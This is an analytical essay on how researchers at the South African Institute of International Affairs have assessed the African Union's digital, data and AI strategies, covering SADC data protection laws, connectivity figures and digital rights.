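# The South African Institute of International Affairs on the African Union's Digital and AI Strategies

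## The institute and the African Union's three strategies

The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) is an independent, non-government think tank, roughly ninety years old, that publishes research on Africa's politics, economies and foreign relations. SAIIA lists the 16-member Southern African Development Community (SADC), the African Union (AU), the European Union and the United Nations among the organisations that call on its expertise. The AU has 55 member states, and between 2020 and 2024 it produced three policy documents that together make up its main plan for digital technology: the Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020–2030), the Data Policy Framework (2022) and the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the AI Strategy, 2024). SAIIA's researchers have written about all three, though unevenly.

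SAIIA organises its research into programmes. Its Futures Programme looks at issues beyond the current policy horizon, a remit that includes digital rights and AI. SAIIA's occasional papers are full-length research papers, while its policy briefings are a few pages long and written for decision-makers. Its policy insights analyse a situation for policymakers and fall between the two in length. The format is worth checking before giving weight to a judgement, because a short briefing leaves little room for defending one. The Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation close to the Christian Democratic Union, supported the long August 2024 paper on digital rights. SAIIA's publications carry a notice that the views in them are the authors' own, which applies to any criticism of the AU.

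Much of SAIIA's commentary on the African Union's strategies appears in papers about SADC, where the continental documents serve as background or as a standard for the region to meet. In July 2026, SAIIA's web page for its work on artificial intelligence listed four publications, three about SADC and one about surveillance in Johannesburg. None was a study of the AI Strategy, and a wider search found no such study. The views of SAIIA's authors on that document can therefore be drawn only from passages in work on other subjects.

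### How an African Union policy takes effect

The AU Commission, the union's secretariat, writes the draft. Ministers responsible for the subject review it in a specialised technical committee. The Executive Council, also made up of ministers, then endorses it. Each government then has to turn the text into national law, policy and institutions, which the AU calls domestication. Little changes inside a country until this happens.

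The public record of how the Data Policy Framework was developed is fairly complete. According to the *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022), the Executive Council asked for a continental data policy in February 2020 and wanted a draft by 2021. The Commission ran an online public consultation, with money and technical help from the German development agency GIZ and the think tank Research ICT Africa. The draft reached communications ministers in October 2021. According to the African Union's *Report of the 4th Ordinary Session of the STC on Communication* (2022), 37 member states joined by video, and the organisers skipped the opening ceremony to focus on reaching a quorum. The ministers gave states one month to send in comments. The Council endorsed the framework on 2–3 February 2022. *The African Union’s Data Policy Framework*, by King’ori, Quee and Dorwart, dates its release to 28 July. The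 process took about two and a half years from request to publication.

Work on the AI Strategy began slowly but finished quickly. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) traces its origins to a 2019 meeting where ministers asked member states to set up a working group on AI. Ministers approved a conceptual framework only in November 2023. The Commission held virtual consultations in April 2024, with technical support from UNESCO, and the Executive Council adopted the strategy in Accra on 18–19 July.

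The regional economic communities sit between the AU and national governments, and SADC covers southern Africa. The AU names eight of these communities and expects them to help their members build capacity, apply the data framework nationally and agree on common rules. It also suggests the SADC Tribunal, which SADC's leaders suspended in 2010, as a forum for cross-border data disputes "once recapacitated". It is less clear how large a part these blocs play in practice. The AU's attendance list for the October 2021 meeting includes one regional economic community, the Central African one, but not SADC's secretariat. However, experts from the regional communities commented at other stages, and two people from SADC are listed among the contributors to the AI Strategy.

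None of the three documents is binding. According to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted a Data Policy Framework*, individual countries decide whether to implement and enforce the data framework, and the same is true of the other two documents. This is normal for AU work in the field. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, reviewed 99 AU documents for their AI content. Apart from the AI Strategy and a handful of directives, it found mostly broad digital policies and communiqués, with non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination.

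The AU can adopt a strategy quickly, but it obliges no one. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it and can take years to enter into force. The AU has one in this area, the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, usually called the Malabo Convention. AU heads of state adopted it in June 2014 in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, but each state still had to ratify it under its own constitution. The African Union's *The Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020-2030)* states that the convention would enter into force thirty days after the Commission received the fifteenth ratification, and sets 2020 as the target. Fifteen states are little more than a quarter of the membership, yet the convention did not enter into force until 8 June 2023, nine years after its adoption.

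All three policy documents still rely on the convention. In its data framework, the African Union lists ratification among the steps a state can take whatever its economic or technical means, and calls it the foundational step towards common rules on processing data. By then the convention was already becoming outdated. The African Union wanted it brought closer to European data protection law in 2020 and reported progress on a review in October 2021, more than a year and a half before the convention had legal force anywhere.

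The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), a trade agreement among AU members, offers another route to binding rules. Its Digital Trade Protocol governs digital commerce. When the data framework appeared, several of the agreement's protocols had yet to be negotiated, and the African Union wanted states to use those negotiations. It proposed competition rules that would open companies' non-personal data to other innovators, and a clause clarifying that copyright and trade secrets give no one control over personal data. These recommendations are not binding as part of a policy framework, but including them in a trade protocol would bind the states that ratify it.

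### What the three documents contain

The Digital Transformation Strategy is the oldest and by far the broadest of the three. The Executive Council endorsed it on 6–7 February 2020. The African Union describes its aim as an integrated and inclusive digital society and economy, in which Africa is a producer and not only a consumer. Its four "foundation pillars" are policy and regulation, infrastructure, skills, and innovation. It also covers six sectors (industry, trade and finance, government, education, health, and agriculture) and five cross-cutting themes, including digital identity, emerging technologies and cybersecurity. AI appears mainly under emerging technologies, alongside blockchain and connected devices.

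Its central goal is a secure digital single market by 2030. People, services and capital would move freely, and individuals and firms could do business online across African borders as they do at home. The other targets are strikingly exact:

- By 2030 everyone on the continent should have a connection of at least 6 megabits per second, at no more than one US cent per megabyte.
- They should reach it through a smart device made in Africa that costs no more than $100, and at least 30% of the content should be developed and hosted on the continent.
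- By 2030, 99.9% of people should have a digital legal identity.
- An online programme should teach basic digital security and privacy skills to 100 million people a year by 2021 and 300 million a year by 2025.

The price target is less ambitious than it looks. One cent per megabyte is about $10 per gigabyte, a high limit for a service meant to be affordable to all. The device target is more ambitious because it would need a manufacturing industry as well as a telecoms policy.

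The African Union's digital transformation strategy is much vaguer about funding than about its targets. *The Draft Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020-2030)* aimed for $20 billion in additional investment from 2020 to 2025, growing to $50 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. The final version replaces that objective with a "digital sovereignty fund" to help close the infrastructure gap, but gives no amount for it. (Digital sovereignty usually means control by a state or region over its own digital infrastructure, data and rules, though people disagree about how far it extends.) For the rest of the funding, the African Union looks to development banks, public-private partnerships and a trust fund for preparing regional projects.

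Its drafters began their list of weaknesses with poor coordination among the continental institutions, and warned that unless this changed the project was "already destined to fail even before being implemented". They also proposed one institutional framework to carry out the strategy and another to monitor it, but left the design of both for later. About twenty months after the endorsement, an African Union report recorded its experts' complaint that resources were limited and that no monitoring framework existed. But the same report lists the development of a monitoring framework among the Commission's achievements, so the framework was presumably still in draft.

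The Data Policy Framework grew out of this strategy and develops one part of it. The African Union wants data to move across African borders as freely as possible, while protecting human rights and national security and sharing the benefits fairly. The framework covers public, industrial and other non-personal data as well as personal data, the subject of most privacy laws. The guiding principles and a section on defining and categorising data come before the longest parts, which deal with "enablers" and data governance. Enablers are the conditions a data economy needs, such as broadband, digital identity, capable institutions and consistent laws. Data governance includes access, security and cross-border transfers. Two more parts cover regional and international cooperation, and implementation.

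Governments would have to pass data protection laws and maintain independent, well-resourced authorities to enforce them. At the continental level, the AU proposed a mechanism for cross-border data flows, a common scheme for categorising and sharing data, a body to oversee transfers of personal data within Africa, and an annual forum on data innovation. The main recommendations contain no numerical targets like those of 2020. Implementation has five phases: adoption, building support, helping states meet preconditions such as broadband, domestication, and collaboration. The phases have no dates and can overlap. Member states are to find the budget for domestication themselves, and the Commission was to write an action plan afterwards.

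The first two documents are in tension over data localisation, or keeping data within a territory, and a government could cite African Union (AU) policy for or against it. In 2020 the AU recommended a law on data localisation and wanted the data behind public e-services hosted in African countries. Two years later it argued that data security does not depend on where the servers are, and that some states wrongly describe data protectionism as sovereignty.

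The AU returned to a wide agenda with the AI Strategy. The strategy's executive summary lists five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities, fostering cooperation and stimulating investment. A later section lists six because it counts governance separately. The first of the strategy's fifteen action areas is governance and regulation. The next four concern the use of AI in the public sector, in priority sectors (such as agriculture, health and education), in private firms and in start-ups. Four more concern capabilities: datasets and computing infrastructure, information integrity and media literacy, skills, and research. The tenth and eleventh are ethical principles and technical standards for safety and security. The last four are investment, regional cooperation, African participation in global AI governance, and partnerships with the rest of the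 world.

The institutions it proposes include an Advisory Board, which would support the AU and its members with research and technical assistance, and a regional AI Ethics Board, described as independent of governments. The Ethics Board would review applications from research groups that want to build novel, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. It would have considerable power if developers had to apply, but the proposal is a single bullet point and leaves open whether they would.

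The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and the creation of the Advisory Board. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects begins only in 2028, which leaves at most three years for them. The section on resources gives no figure for funding. The AU intends to write a financing strategy, set up a regional fund for responsible AI with public, private and philanthropic contributions, and hold two forums on finance before 2030.

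The African Union's economic case for AI is less certain than its figures suggest. It cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP". But in the same document it puts the combined GDP of the free trade area at about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion over 40% of the total. It also acknowledges that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking.

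The AI Strategy depends on national governments even more openly than its predecessors did. The AU gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domesticating it through their own AI strategies. When the Executive Council adopted it, six countries had a stand-alone strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Only Mauritius belongs to SADC, the region SAIIA's authors know best.

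## The Digital Transformation Strategy and the gap between policy and practice, 2020–2022

SAIIA's main comment on the Digital Transformation Strategy is in *SADC Futures of Digital Geopolitics* (Hofmeyr, Wolf and Cloete 2022), published in October 2022, more than two and a half years after the AU endorsed the strategy. The paper examines how southern Africa could build a digital economy without handing control of it to foreign powers. Jan Hofmeyr heads research and policy at the Institute for Justice and Reconciliation in Cape Town. Ndeapo Wolf and Deon Cloete work in SAIIA's Futures Programme, which Cloete leads. The paper draws on published work and a handful of interviews from 2021, including one with Pansy Tlakula of South Africa's Information Regulator. The Konrad Adenauer Stiftung supported this paper too. Only a few sentences deal directly with the strategy, and much of the rest is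 about the United States, China and Europe.

### Three models of digital governance

Hofmeyr and colleagues compare the three powers by their general approach, the role of government and the protection of privacy. They later describe SADC under the same headings.

| | General approach | Role of government | Privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An open internet, with data flowing freely across borders | Regulates a private industry from a distance and after the event | Stronger against government than against companies |
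| China | Digital sovereignty centred on the state and its security | Directs innovation towards national priorities | Stronger against companies than against government |
| Europe | Digital sovereignty centred on people's rights | Creates good conditions for an industry with democratic values | Protects people against both |
| SADC | Digital sovereignty through regional integration, for inclusive growth | Regulates a private industry from a distance and after the event | Stronger against government than against companies |

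The American model, in their account, began when Google discovered that it could make money from records of people's behaviour through targeted advertising. Other large firms copied the idea, and lawmakers mostly intervened late. In China, companies operate largely independently of the state until they clash with its plans. The authorities then restrain them, as when they stopped the share offering of Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. The European Union has no company on the scale of Google or Tencent, so its influence comes from regulation, which foreign firms follow because they want access to its market. No African country has that leverage alone, though the authors expect the continent's young and growing population to provide some.

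The SADC row is puzzling because its first entry describes an ambition, while the other two repeat the American entries word for word in the original. Perhaps the region's governments talk about sovereignty but practise something closer to the American model, which would fit the paper's wider argument. But the paper never draws that conclusion, and the privacy entry contradicts criticism elsewhere in the text. There, the paper says that many southern African countries have little more than a vague constitutional right to privacy, and that the gaps can leave more power with state bodies. It is hard to see how such laws protect people mainly against government. A single row could only roughly describe 16 countries in any case.

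A diagram in the paper has a similar problem. Its scale runs from human-centred and regulated to state-centred and deregulated, but the paper describes China as state-centred and tightly regulated, so China fits neither end.

Hofmeyr and colleagues judge that China is ahead in Africa. It offers low prices, favourable financing and technical training through the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei accounts for half of the continent's 3G networks and 70% of its 4G networks. American companies have responded with undersea cables, and in 2021 the EU announced €150 billion of investment in Africa, only part of it digital. Hofmeyr and colleagues find limited evidence that China tries to impose its governance model on other countries, but a few pages later they cite a 2019 report in which the Carnegie Endowment, an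 American think tank, accuses China of exporting "authoritarian tech" to promote an alternative to Western governance. They do not weigh the two claims against each other.

The competition has widened since then. In *Africa's Digital Edge*, a brief for the EU's own security studies institute, Bômont and Marangio (2026) add South Korea and India to the list of competitors and find that African governments are looking for more varied suppliers. This gives governments more room to bargain than they would have if only three models were competing.

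### From shared principles to weak practice

Hofmeyr and colleagues present the Digital Transformation Strategy as the AU's response to concerns about digital dependence and as a pursuit of digital sovereignty. The strategy's text partly supports this reading. Its stated objective includes African ownership of the tools of digital management, and it sets targets for African-made smartphones and locally hosted content. But ownership comes last in a list that starts with integration, growth and jobs. The strategy's central goal is a digital single market, in which governments give up some control over their own digital rules, so greater sovereignty for the continent can reduce that of individual states.

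In their view, there is progress at the continental level, where the strategy, the Data Policy Framework and a declaration on free expression by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights show growing agreement on broad principles. That is probably right, although governments lose little by agreeing to non-binding documents.

The regional blocs still have to align their own agendas with these principles. For SADC, the relevant texts are a development plan for 2020–2030 and a 2001 declaration on information technology, by then more than twenty years old. The source cited for this point is *What is Africa's Digital Agenda?* (Abimbola, Aggad and Ndzendze, 2021), a brief from the Africa Policy Research Institute (APRI) in Berlin.

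An earlier SAIIA author had expected more from the regional blocs. Tempest (2020), in *The Digital Economy and Ecommerce in Africa*, called the AU "unwieldy", with too many political checks and balances to drive the free trade area forward. Tempest thought regional communities could follow a blueprint agreed at continental level and move their members forward at a pace that suited them. Tempest also thought it would help that many countries belong to more than one community, though overlapping memberships could just as easily leave a country with conflicting rules. As head of the industry group Ecommerce Forum Africa, Tempest had a practical interest in simple law. The report advises governments to resist pressure from trade partners to adopt overly complex data laws, and to transfer personal data between countries using standard contracts under the Malabo Convention, which was not yet in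 force. If Hofmeyr and colleagues are right, though, SADC at least was not yet leading its members as Tempest had hoped.

National laws are another weak point. The paper calls them disparate, again citing Abimbola and colleagues, and suggests that vague laws may suit some governments, especially where one party dominates. It bases that suggestion on a 2018 report on cybersecurity in Namibia, which is thin evidence for a claim about a whole region.

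The most important claim for the AU is that African policymakers have been keener to write policies than to carry them out. Hofmeyr and colleagues took this claim from *Europe's Digital Strategy in Africa* (Iyer 2021), a short article for APRI, and did not survey implementation themselves. Neema Iyer, who founded the Ugandan civic technology organisation Pollicy, wrote that African leaders appeared to be doing "far too much policymaking and far too little policy implementation". The article is mainly about European policy, and the only figure Iyer gives near this sentence is that eight countries had ratified the Malabo Convention. That is evidence of slow ratification, not of failure to carry out existing policies. Iyer's better evidence is the AU's own admission of poor coordination and weak monitoring.

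There are two more reasons for caution. Abimbola and colleagues thank Iyer for reviewing their brief, so the paper's main sources on regional alignment and on implementation are not independent. Iyer was also writing only 21 months into a ten-year strategy, with a pandemic under way for most of that time. Almost any plan of this size would have produced more policy than results by then.

Hofmeyr and colleagues end their argument by warning that where regional bodies do little to check national policy, governments can use rules made in the name of digital sovereignty to entrench themselves and suppress dissent. Both democrats and authoritarians can use the term to justify their policies. As signs of democratic decline, they list internet shutdowns, social media taxes and censorship, again drawing on Iyer. They also describe surveillance cameras in South African cities, citing a 2021 SAIIA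 briefing by Michael Kwet on Johannesburg, and say that the technology tends to profile poor and Black people. These abuses are serious, but Hofmeyr and colleagues do not show that any government justified them as digital sovereignty, or that closer oversight by SADC would have prevented them. Even so, they sensibly recommend that the AU's main documents spell out what its commitments to democracy and human rights mean online.

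### Recommendations to the AU and SADC

Hofmeyr and colleagues want the AU and the SADC Secretariat to develop data sovereignty frameworks, harmonise national strategies and expand technical training. They warn that such frameworks may simply let local elites replace international ones in profiting from the exploitation of personal data. To prevent this, they propose ethical, rights-based regulation in each country, which the Data Policy Framework would help coordinate. But this safeguard depends on national regulation, which they have just described as weak.

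The recommendations for national governments prioritise human rights and "privacy by design", the practice of building data protection into a system from the start. They also call for more funding for regulators such as South Africa's Information Regulator and Ghana's Data Protection Commission, and for treating data as a collective resource, whereas current frameworks put individual and business interests first. They do not explain how treating data this way fits with stronger privacy. A government that regards personal data as collective property may feel freer to use it without asking.

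They also want international organisations to help African states gain influence in the bodies that set technical standards, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, and suggest that African governments use the large contracts they award as leverage. Standards determine which equipment works together, and the companies that dominate a market usually shape them, but Africa has few such companies. For trade, Tempest similarly proposed that the regional communities or the AfCFTA secretariat represent African states at the World Trade Organization, where only four of them had joined the talks on e-commerce.

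Hofmeyr and colleagues see home-grown technology companies as the most secure long-term route to sovereignty, but admit that it will be slow. Investment in African technology start-ups had grown sixfold in five years to $1.2 billion, but this was less than 1% of the American figure.

Their most surprising advice is on infrastructure. They want the African Development Bank and the Development Bank of Southern Africa to help expand an integrated continental network. As an alternative, they suggest that China's Digital Silk Road could support the region's move to 5G, even though Huawei is already dominant and they spend many pages on the risk of depending on foreign technology. The suggestion doesn't quite contradict their warnings, since Chinese finance may be the cheapest on offer and they ask elsewhere for transparent procurement that serves African needs. But they attach no conditions to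 it, such as a limit on any one supplier's share or a rule about access to the data. They also give no costs or deadlines for any of their recommendations, so it is hard to know what a ministry with little money should do first.

### Connectivity and the strategy at its midpoint

Using ITU statistics, Hofmeyr and colleagues put the share of Africans online at one-third and the share with access at home at 23%. Tempest had put the share online at a quarter in 2020. AfriqueITNews' *Connectivité : L'Afrique reste la région la moins connectée au monde* (2026) reports the ITU's 2026 estimate as 42%, up from 27% in 2020. Africa remains the least connected region, and ITU (2026) estimates the world average at 76%. The 15-percentage-point rise is substantial, but at the same pace only about half of Africans would be online in 2030, the strategy's target year for connecting everyone.

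The ITU revises its estimates for earlier years as new data arrive, so figures from different editions do not form a reliable trend. Its first estimate for Africa in 2024 was 38%, and ITU (2025) then gave 36% for 2025. The lower figure probably reflects better data rather than a fall in internet use. The ITU also counts Egypt, Morocco and other North African countries in a separate Arab States region, where 70% of people were online in 2025. The share across all 55 AU members is therefore probably higher than 42%.

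Mobile broadband covers 92% of Africa's population, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own devices, so lack of a signal is no longer the main obstacle. allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026) reports these figures from an index of digital development in Africa published by the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. The ITU's figure for internet use is higher, partly because it includes people who go online in other ways, such as on a shared phone. The GSMA attributes the gap to the cost of devices, limited digital skills and a lack of relevant local content. Data is also expensive. In the least developed countries, most of which are African, the ITU puts the median price of a mobile broadband package at 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times the usual affordability target.

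This weakens the case for making 5G a priority. *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026* (Baburajan, 2026) reports that 4G already reached 83% of Africans in 2025, while 5G reached 15%. Most people who are still offline would benefit more from a cheaper phone than from a faster network.

SAIIA's *Strengthening Africa's Digital Infrastructure for Greater Economic Resilience*, a paper from 2023 or later, puts more emphasis on cables. It recommends that the African Development Bank concentrate on overland cable networks, particularly to landlocked countries, and leave national governments to build the final stretch to users. Private investors regard these cables as risky, but more of them should make connections cheaper and more reliable. However, the bank divides its digital funding between infrastructure, skills and the use of technology in different sectors, and moving money out of skills would neglect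 one of the barriers that the GSMA identifies.

For last-mile connections, SAIIA's paper proposes bonds that repay private investors once a project achieves an agreed social result, with the terms written into a blockchain. This could make the terms transparent, but someone would still have to check that a village was properly connected, and the government would still have to find the money to repay investors.

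The same paper addresses fragmented policy. Countries with different rules have less leverage when they negotiate with multinational technology companies. The paper proposes a continental forum, modelled on an arrangement in South-East Asia, to develop common rules for members of the free trade area. The forum would promote enforcement of those rules while leaving states their "policy sovereignty", and it is unclear how it could do both. The paper claims that fragmentation is worse at continental level than within countries, but its only source for this is a 2017 conference paper about South Africa, which predates the strategy.

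Connectivity figures cannot show whether governments have carried out the strategy, because operators build networks for profit and would have built many of them anyway. CIO Africa's *Africa's Digital Transformation Strategy At Midpoint*, an unsigned review in the trade press, looks at implementation more directly. It finds progress on continental frameworks for data and digital identity, but implementation varies widely between countries, and arrangements for coordination and finance are immature. It predicts "partial but meaningful success" by 2030, with full integration of the digital market improbable. This broadly supports what Iyer wrote in 2021, but it is not strong evidence, because the review names few sources and credits the strategy with a "catalytic effect" on private business without showing one. It also says the strategy's design includes a monitoring framework, although the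 AU's experts complained in 2021 that none existed.

The AU's public position was more positive. Abou-Zeid (2023), in *Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa 2020*, writing as its commissioner for infrastructure and energy, described implementation as progressing despite gaps in infrastructure, connectivity and digital literacy. The GSMA's index gives this view some support. Wang and Wang (2026), in *报告称非洲数字化进程有进展 互联网使用鸿沟仍突出*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, note that ten of the 54 countries assessed now combine strong digital development with a strong policy environment, up from three in 2024 (Kenya and two SADC members, Mauritius and South Africa). The other 44 do not yet combine both, and the index reflects the GSMA's own view of good regulation as an association of mobile operators.

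## Data protection, rights and hopes for an AI strategy, 2022–2024

SAIIA's second long paper on SADC's digital future focuses more on what governments and companies do to people with technology than on who controls it. In *Futures of Digital Rights in SADC*, Musoni, Mzinyati and Cloete (2024) argue that the region plans its digital development mainly for economic ends and that people's rights suffer as a result. Melody Musoni, of the European Centre for Development Policy Management, used to advise the SADC Secretariat on data protection. Litha Mzinyati was a master's student in international relations, and Deon Cloete also co-wrote the 2022 paper. The 2024 paper was published in August as Occasional Paper 358, but many of its legal facts date from October 2023 or earlier, and a few were already out of date by publication.

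The authors view the AU more favourably than SADC, which they think has done little of its own to develop a regional strategy on digital rights. They read the Digital Transformation Strategy's goals of affordable internet access, digital skills and data protection as rights goals, which is a generous reading of a plan whose central aim is a single market.

### Rights on paper and in practice

The legal review covers internet access, free expression online, access to information and privacy. Most SADC states do not recognise internet access as a right in itself, although a 2019 declaration by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights urges them to make access universal and affordable. Governments in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Zambia and Zimbabwe have disrupted the internet around elections or protests. In Malawi, a 2016 law lets the government restrict access to protect public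 order or national security. Musoni and colleagues want states to outlaw shutdowns unless they are necessary, proportionate and subject to judicial oversight. Since governments usually say that a shutdown is necessary, the protection this offers would depend largely on how independent the judges are.

Free expression has constitutional protection across the region, but other laws undercut it. Zimbabwe's criminal code punishes people for publishing falsehoods, and Angola's state security law punishes insults to the president. The authors praise Namibia for the freedom it gives journalists and Malawi for repealing its sedition laws.

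The institute's most useful comparison on privacy is between South Africa and Botswana. South Africa's Constitutional Court found the country's interception law invalid in 2021, partly because the state never had to tell people afterwards that it had intercepted their communications. Botswana's rules give weaker protection against arbitrary surveillance. But even in South Africa, the judge who oversees interceptions complained after the ruling that unlawful interception was continuing. Governments are also collecting more data that they could misuse. Tanzania and Mozambique, for example, require a photograph and fingerprints from anyone who registers a SIM card, and Mozambique has no general data protection law.

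### Data protection laws and regulators

Musoni and colleagues counted 12 SADC states with data protection laws in October 2023. Namibia and Malawi had drafts, and Mozambique and Comoros had neither a law nor a draft. Only seven of the 12 had fully working regulators: Angola, Botswana, Eswatini, Mauritius, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Across Africa, 18 countries had no data protection law, which implies that 37 of the AU's 55 members did.

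The total has risen since. Financial Fortune Media lists Cameroon, Ethiopia and Malawi among the countries with recent laws, and MyJoyOnline reports that Djibouti, The Gambia and Burundi followed between June 2025 and January 2026. Adding these six to the 37 gives 43, close to the latest counts. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa*, a tracker run by a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, counted 44 countries with laws and 37 working regulators in April 2026. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) cites a count by Yellow Card, a cryptocurrency payments company, of 45 laws and 39 regulators. So about ten AU members still have no law, and about six have a law but no working regulator.

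The exact totals are uncertain. CIPIT counts seven countries without a general law, which added to its 44 makes 51, not the 54 it says it covers. Such differences can arise from cases like Comoros. Data Protection Africa's *Comoros Data Protection Factsheet* lists the country as having no law, but the Comoros Ministry of Justice's *Loi du 26 juin 2014 portant protection des données à caractère personnel* (2014) is the official text of one. Sources disagree about when it was passed, so Musoni and colleagues may have overlooked it.

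Malawi has moved from a draft to a law. Namibia's government was still finalising a bill in 2026, according to ITWeb Africa's *Namibia pushes cyber security reforms*. Mozambique now has a bill too, which would bring it into line with the Malabo Convention, as the law firm PLMJ explains in its briefing *Mozambique*.

Namibia and Mozambique, which had no data protection laws of their own in October 2023, have both ratified that convention, along with Angola, Mauritius and Zambia. South Africa, which had the region's best-known regulator, was not among the five. Ratification is therefore a poor guide to how well a country protects its people. It has also been slow, and Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, wrote after July 2024 that the convention still had only 15 ratifications.

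SADC's 2013 Model Law on data protection has had limited influence. It gave members a text to adapt, but Gide, a French law firm, finds that they did little with it. Musoni and colleagues say the European Union's data protection regulation inspired several of the region's laws, including rights to correct personal data and to move it to another company. Many African firms already followed the European rules to serve European customers, which gave governments a ready model that SADC could not match.

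Enforcement has become more active in at least some countries. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026) reports that South Africa's Information Regulator gave selected organisations 14 days to show that they comply with the law. Tanzania, which was not on the 2023 list of working regulators, set an April 2026 deadline for organisations to register and planned audits afterwards. SADC members also discussed forming a bloc of data protection authorities.

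Musoni and colleagues admire the South African regulator but overstate what it did in one case. They write that it sued the police for sharing personal information about rape victims, but they cite a media statement whose title refers only to an assessment of possible violations.

### Sending personal data across a border

A simple case shows why a single market needs both laws and enforcement. Suppose a medical insurer in Johannesburg wants a company in Maputo, Mozambique, to process its claims. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act allows the transfer if a law, a binding contract or binding corporate rules would protect the data adequately in the other country, or on a few other grounds, such as the patient's consent. Mozambique's constitution calls for legislation on personal data, but the country has yet to approve any, according to *Data Protection in Mozambique*, a guide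 by the international law firm DLA Piper. The insurer therefore relies on a contract. Because health records are sensitive, it also needs the South African regulator's authorisation before it sends them to a country without adequate protection.

If an employee in Maputo sells the records, the insurer can sue the company for breach of contract, and a patient can complain to the South African regulator about the insurer. But the regulator has no power to inspect or fine a company in Mozambique, and the patient has no general data protection law to invoke there. Mozambique has opened an online platform where people can report breaches of their data, according to Tech Hive Advisory, but the officials who receive the reports have little law to apply. If a Mozambican security agency demanded the records, the contract would protect the patient even less, since it does not bind the state.

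Passing the bill would help only if someone enforced it. Without a working regulator, the insurer could still argue that the new law protects the data adequately, and might drop some of the safeguards in its contract, which could leave the patient worse off. Lusa (2026), the Portuguese news agency, quotes the head of Mozambique's ICT institute as saying that new laws on the digital space need effective implementation.

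The Malabo Convention would not solve this either. It restricts sending personal data only when the destination is outside the AU, which implies that data is safe in every member state.

In a digital single market, many thousands of firms would make such transfers, and governments would have agreed in advance not to block most of them. Musoni and colleagues fear that this would expose people in SADC to abuses by other African governments that ignore their human rights commitments, and by companies that look for places with weak rules. They worry especially about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, who could face more surveillance, censorship and hate speech. Their source is a 2019 article from a European digital rights network. Hostile content already crosses borders on social media without any trade agreement. The risk from data is more convincing, because messages or purchases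 that are harmless in South Africa could become evidence for the police if a company stored them in a country that criminalises gay relationships.

The paper describes the AfCFTA's Digital Trade Protocol as still under negotiation, but AU heads of state had adopted it in February 2024, six months before the paper came out. They adopted its annexes, including one on cross-border data transfers, a year after the protocol. States that join the protocol must let data, including personal data, cross borders for digital trade, with exceptions for security and legitimate public policy. They must also have a legal framework that protects personal data. This partly addresses the authors' concern, because it ties the free flow of data to a minimum of protection. It is less clear whether a law with no working regulator would meet the requirement.

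*Cross-border data flows in Africa*, a report by Makumbirofa, Akello and Omar for the think tank Research ICT Africa, finds that most national rules align only loosely with AfCFTA commitments. Many countries require data to stay at home or make firms obtain permission before sending it abroad, and few have good ways to recognise one another's laws as adequate. Makumbirofa and colleagues think borders are too closed for the single market to work, whereas Musoni and colleagues fear what will happen when they open. These positions are compatible, because a regulator that trusts its counterpart in another country has less reason to stop the data. Makumbirofa and colleagues accordingly recommend stronger data protection authorities as well as fewer unnecessary restrictions.

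The AU has been slow to develop shared data rules. Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations* reports that experts met in Addis Ababa in December 2025 to review draft rules on data categories and cross-border flows planned under the Data Policy Framework, along with an open data strategy. That was almost four years after ministers endorsed the framework, and the drafts still had to go to the AU's policy organs for adoption.

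Data categories matter because crop prices and medical records need different rules. The draft on cross-border flows proposes ways for countries to trust one another's handling of data. The African Union's AI Strategy calls for another regional instrument, on sharing and transferring data for AI. Unless the AU and the AfCFTA secretariat align these texts, a company could face a trade annex, a continental framework and an AI instrument that all govern the same transfer.

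### Data justice and the Data Policy Framework

Privacy law mostly protects people from misuse of data about them. Data justice also concerns whether the data represents them fairly and what happens to them as a result. Musoni and colleagues take the idea from the Data Policy Framework, which treats data as a strategic asset for policymaking, economic development and innovation. They suggest that SADC use it to develop a common strategy, with rules that redress inequality and help people exercise their rights.

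Their own definition is more demanding than the AU's. They want the data that goes into and comes out of a system to be free of any historical or structural inequality or bias, which is impossible for data about an unequal society. A government could assess the AU's criterion, which is fairness in how far data makes people visible, represents them or exposes them to discrimination.

The two aims can also conflict. A state may need to collect more data about poor or rural people to represent them fairly, and the biometric registers that the paper raises concerns about do this. Malawi's national register makes the people in it easier to track, but anyone missing from it may struggle to obtain services. The paper does not say how SADC should balance the two aims.

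Musoni and colleagues list the framework among the early signs of a better future for digital rights, but note that it covers only data. It does little to prevent an internet shutdown or protect a journalist facing prosecution over a social media post. A government could follow it closely and still do many of the things the legal review condemns.

### Preferred futures for 2035

The paper also reports on a workshop with digital rights experts, but omits how many took part and how the authors chose them. The workshop used a method called Three Horizons. The first horizon is the present system, including the parts that no longer work. The second is the transition, in which new ideas compete, and the third is the future that participants want. Participants then sorted innovations into those that would prolong the present system and those that would help replace it.

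The first group included small cuts in data prices, and the second included stronger encryption and more say for citizens over their data. Both included free devices for people who cannot afford them. The first group also included the idea of making citizens automatic shareholders in companies that profit from their data. This idea fits poorly with the workshop's vision for 2035, which treats rights over personal data as part of human autonomy and not as property.

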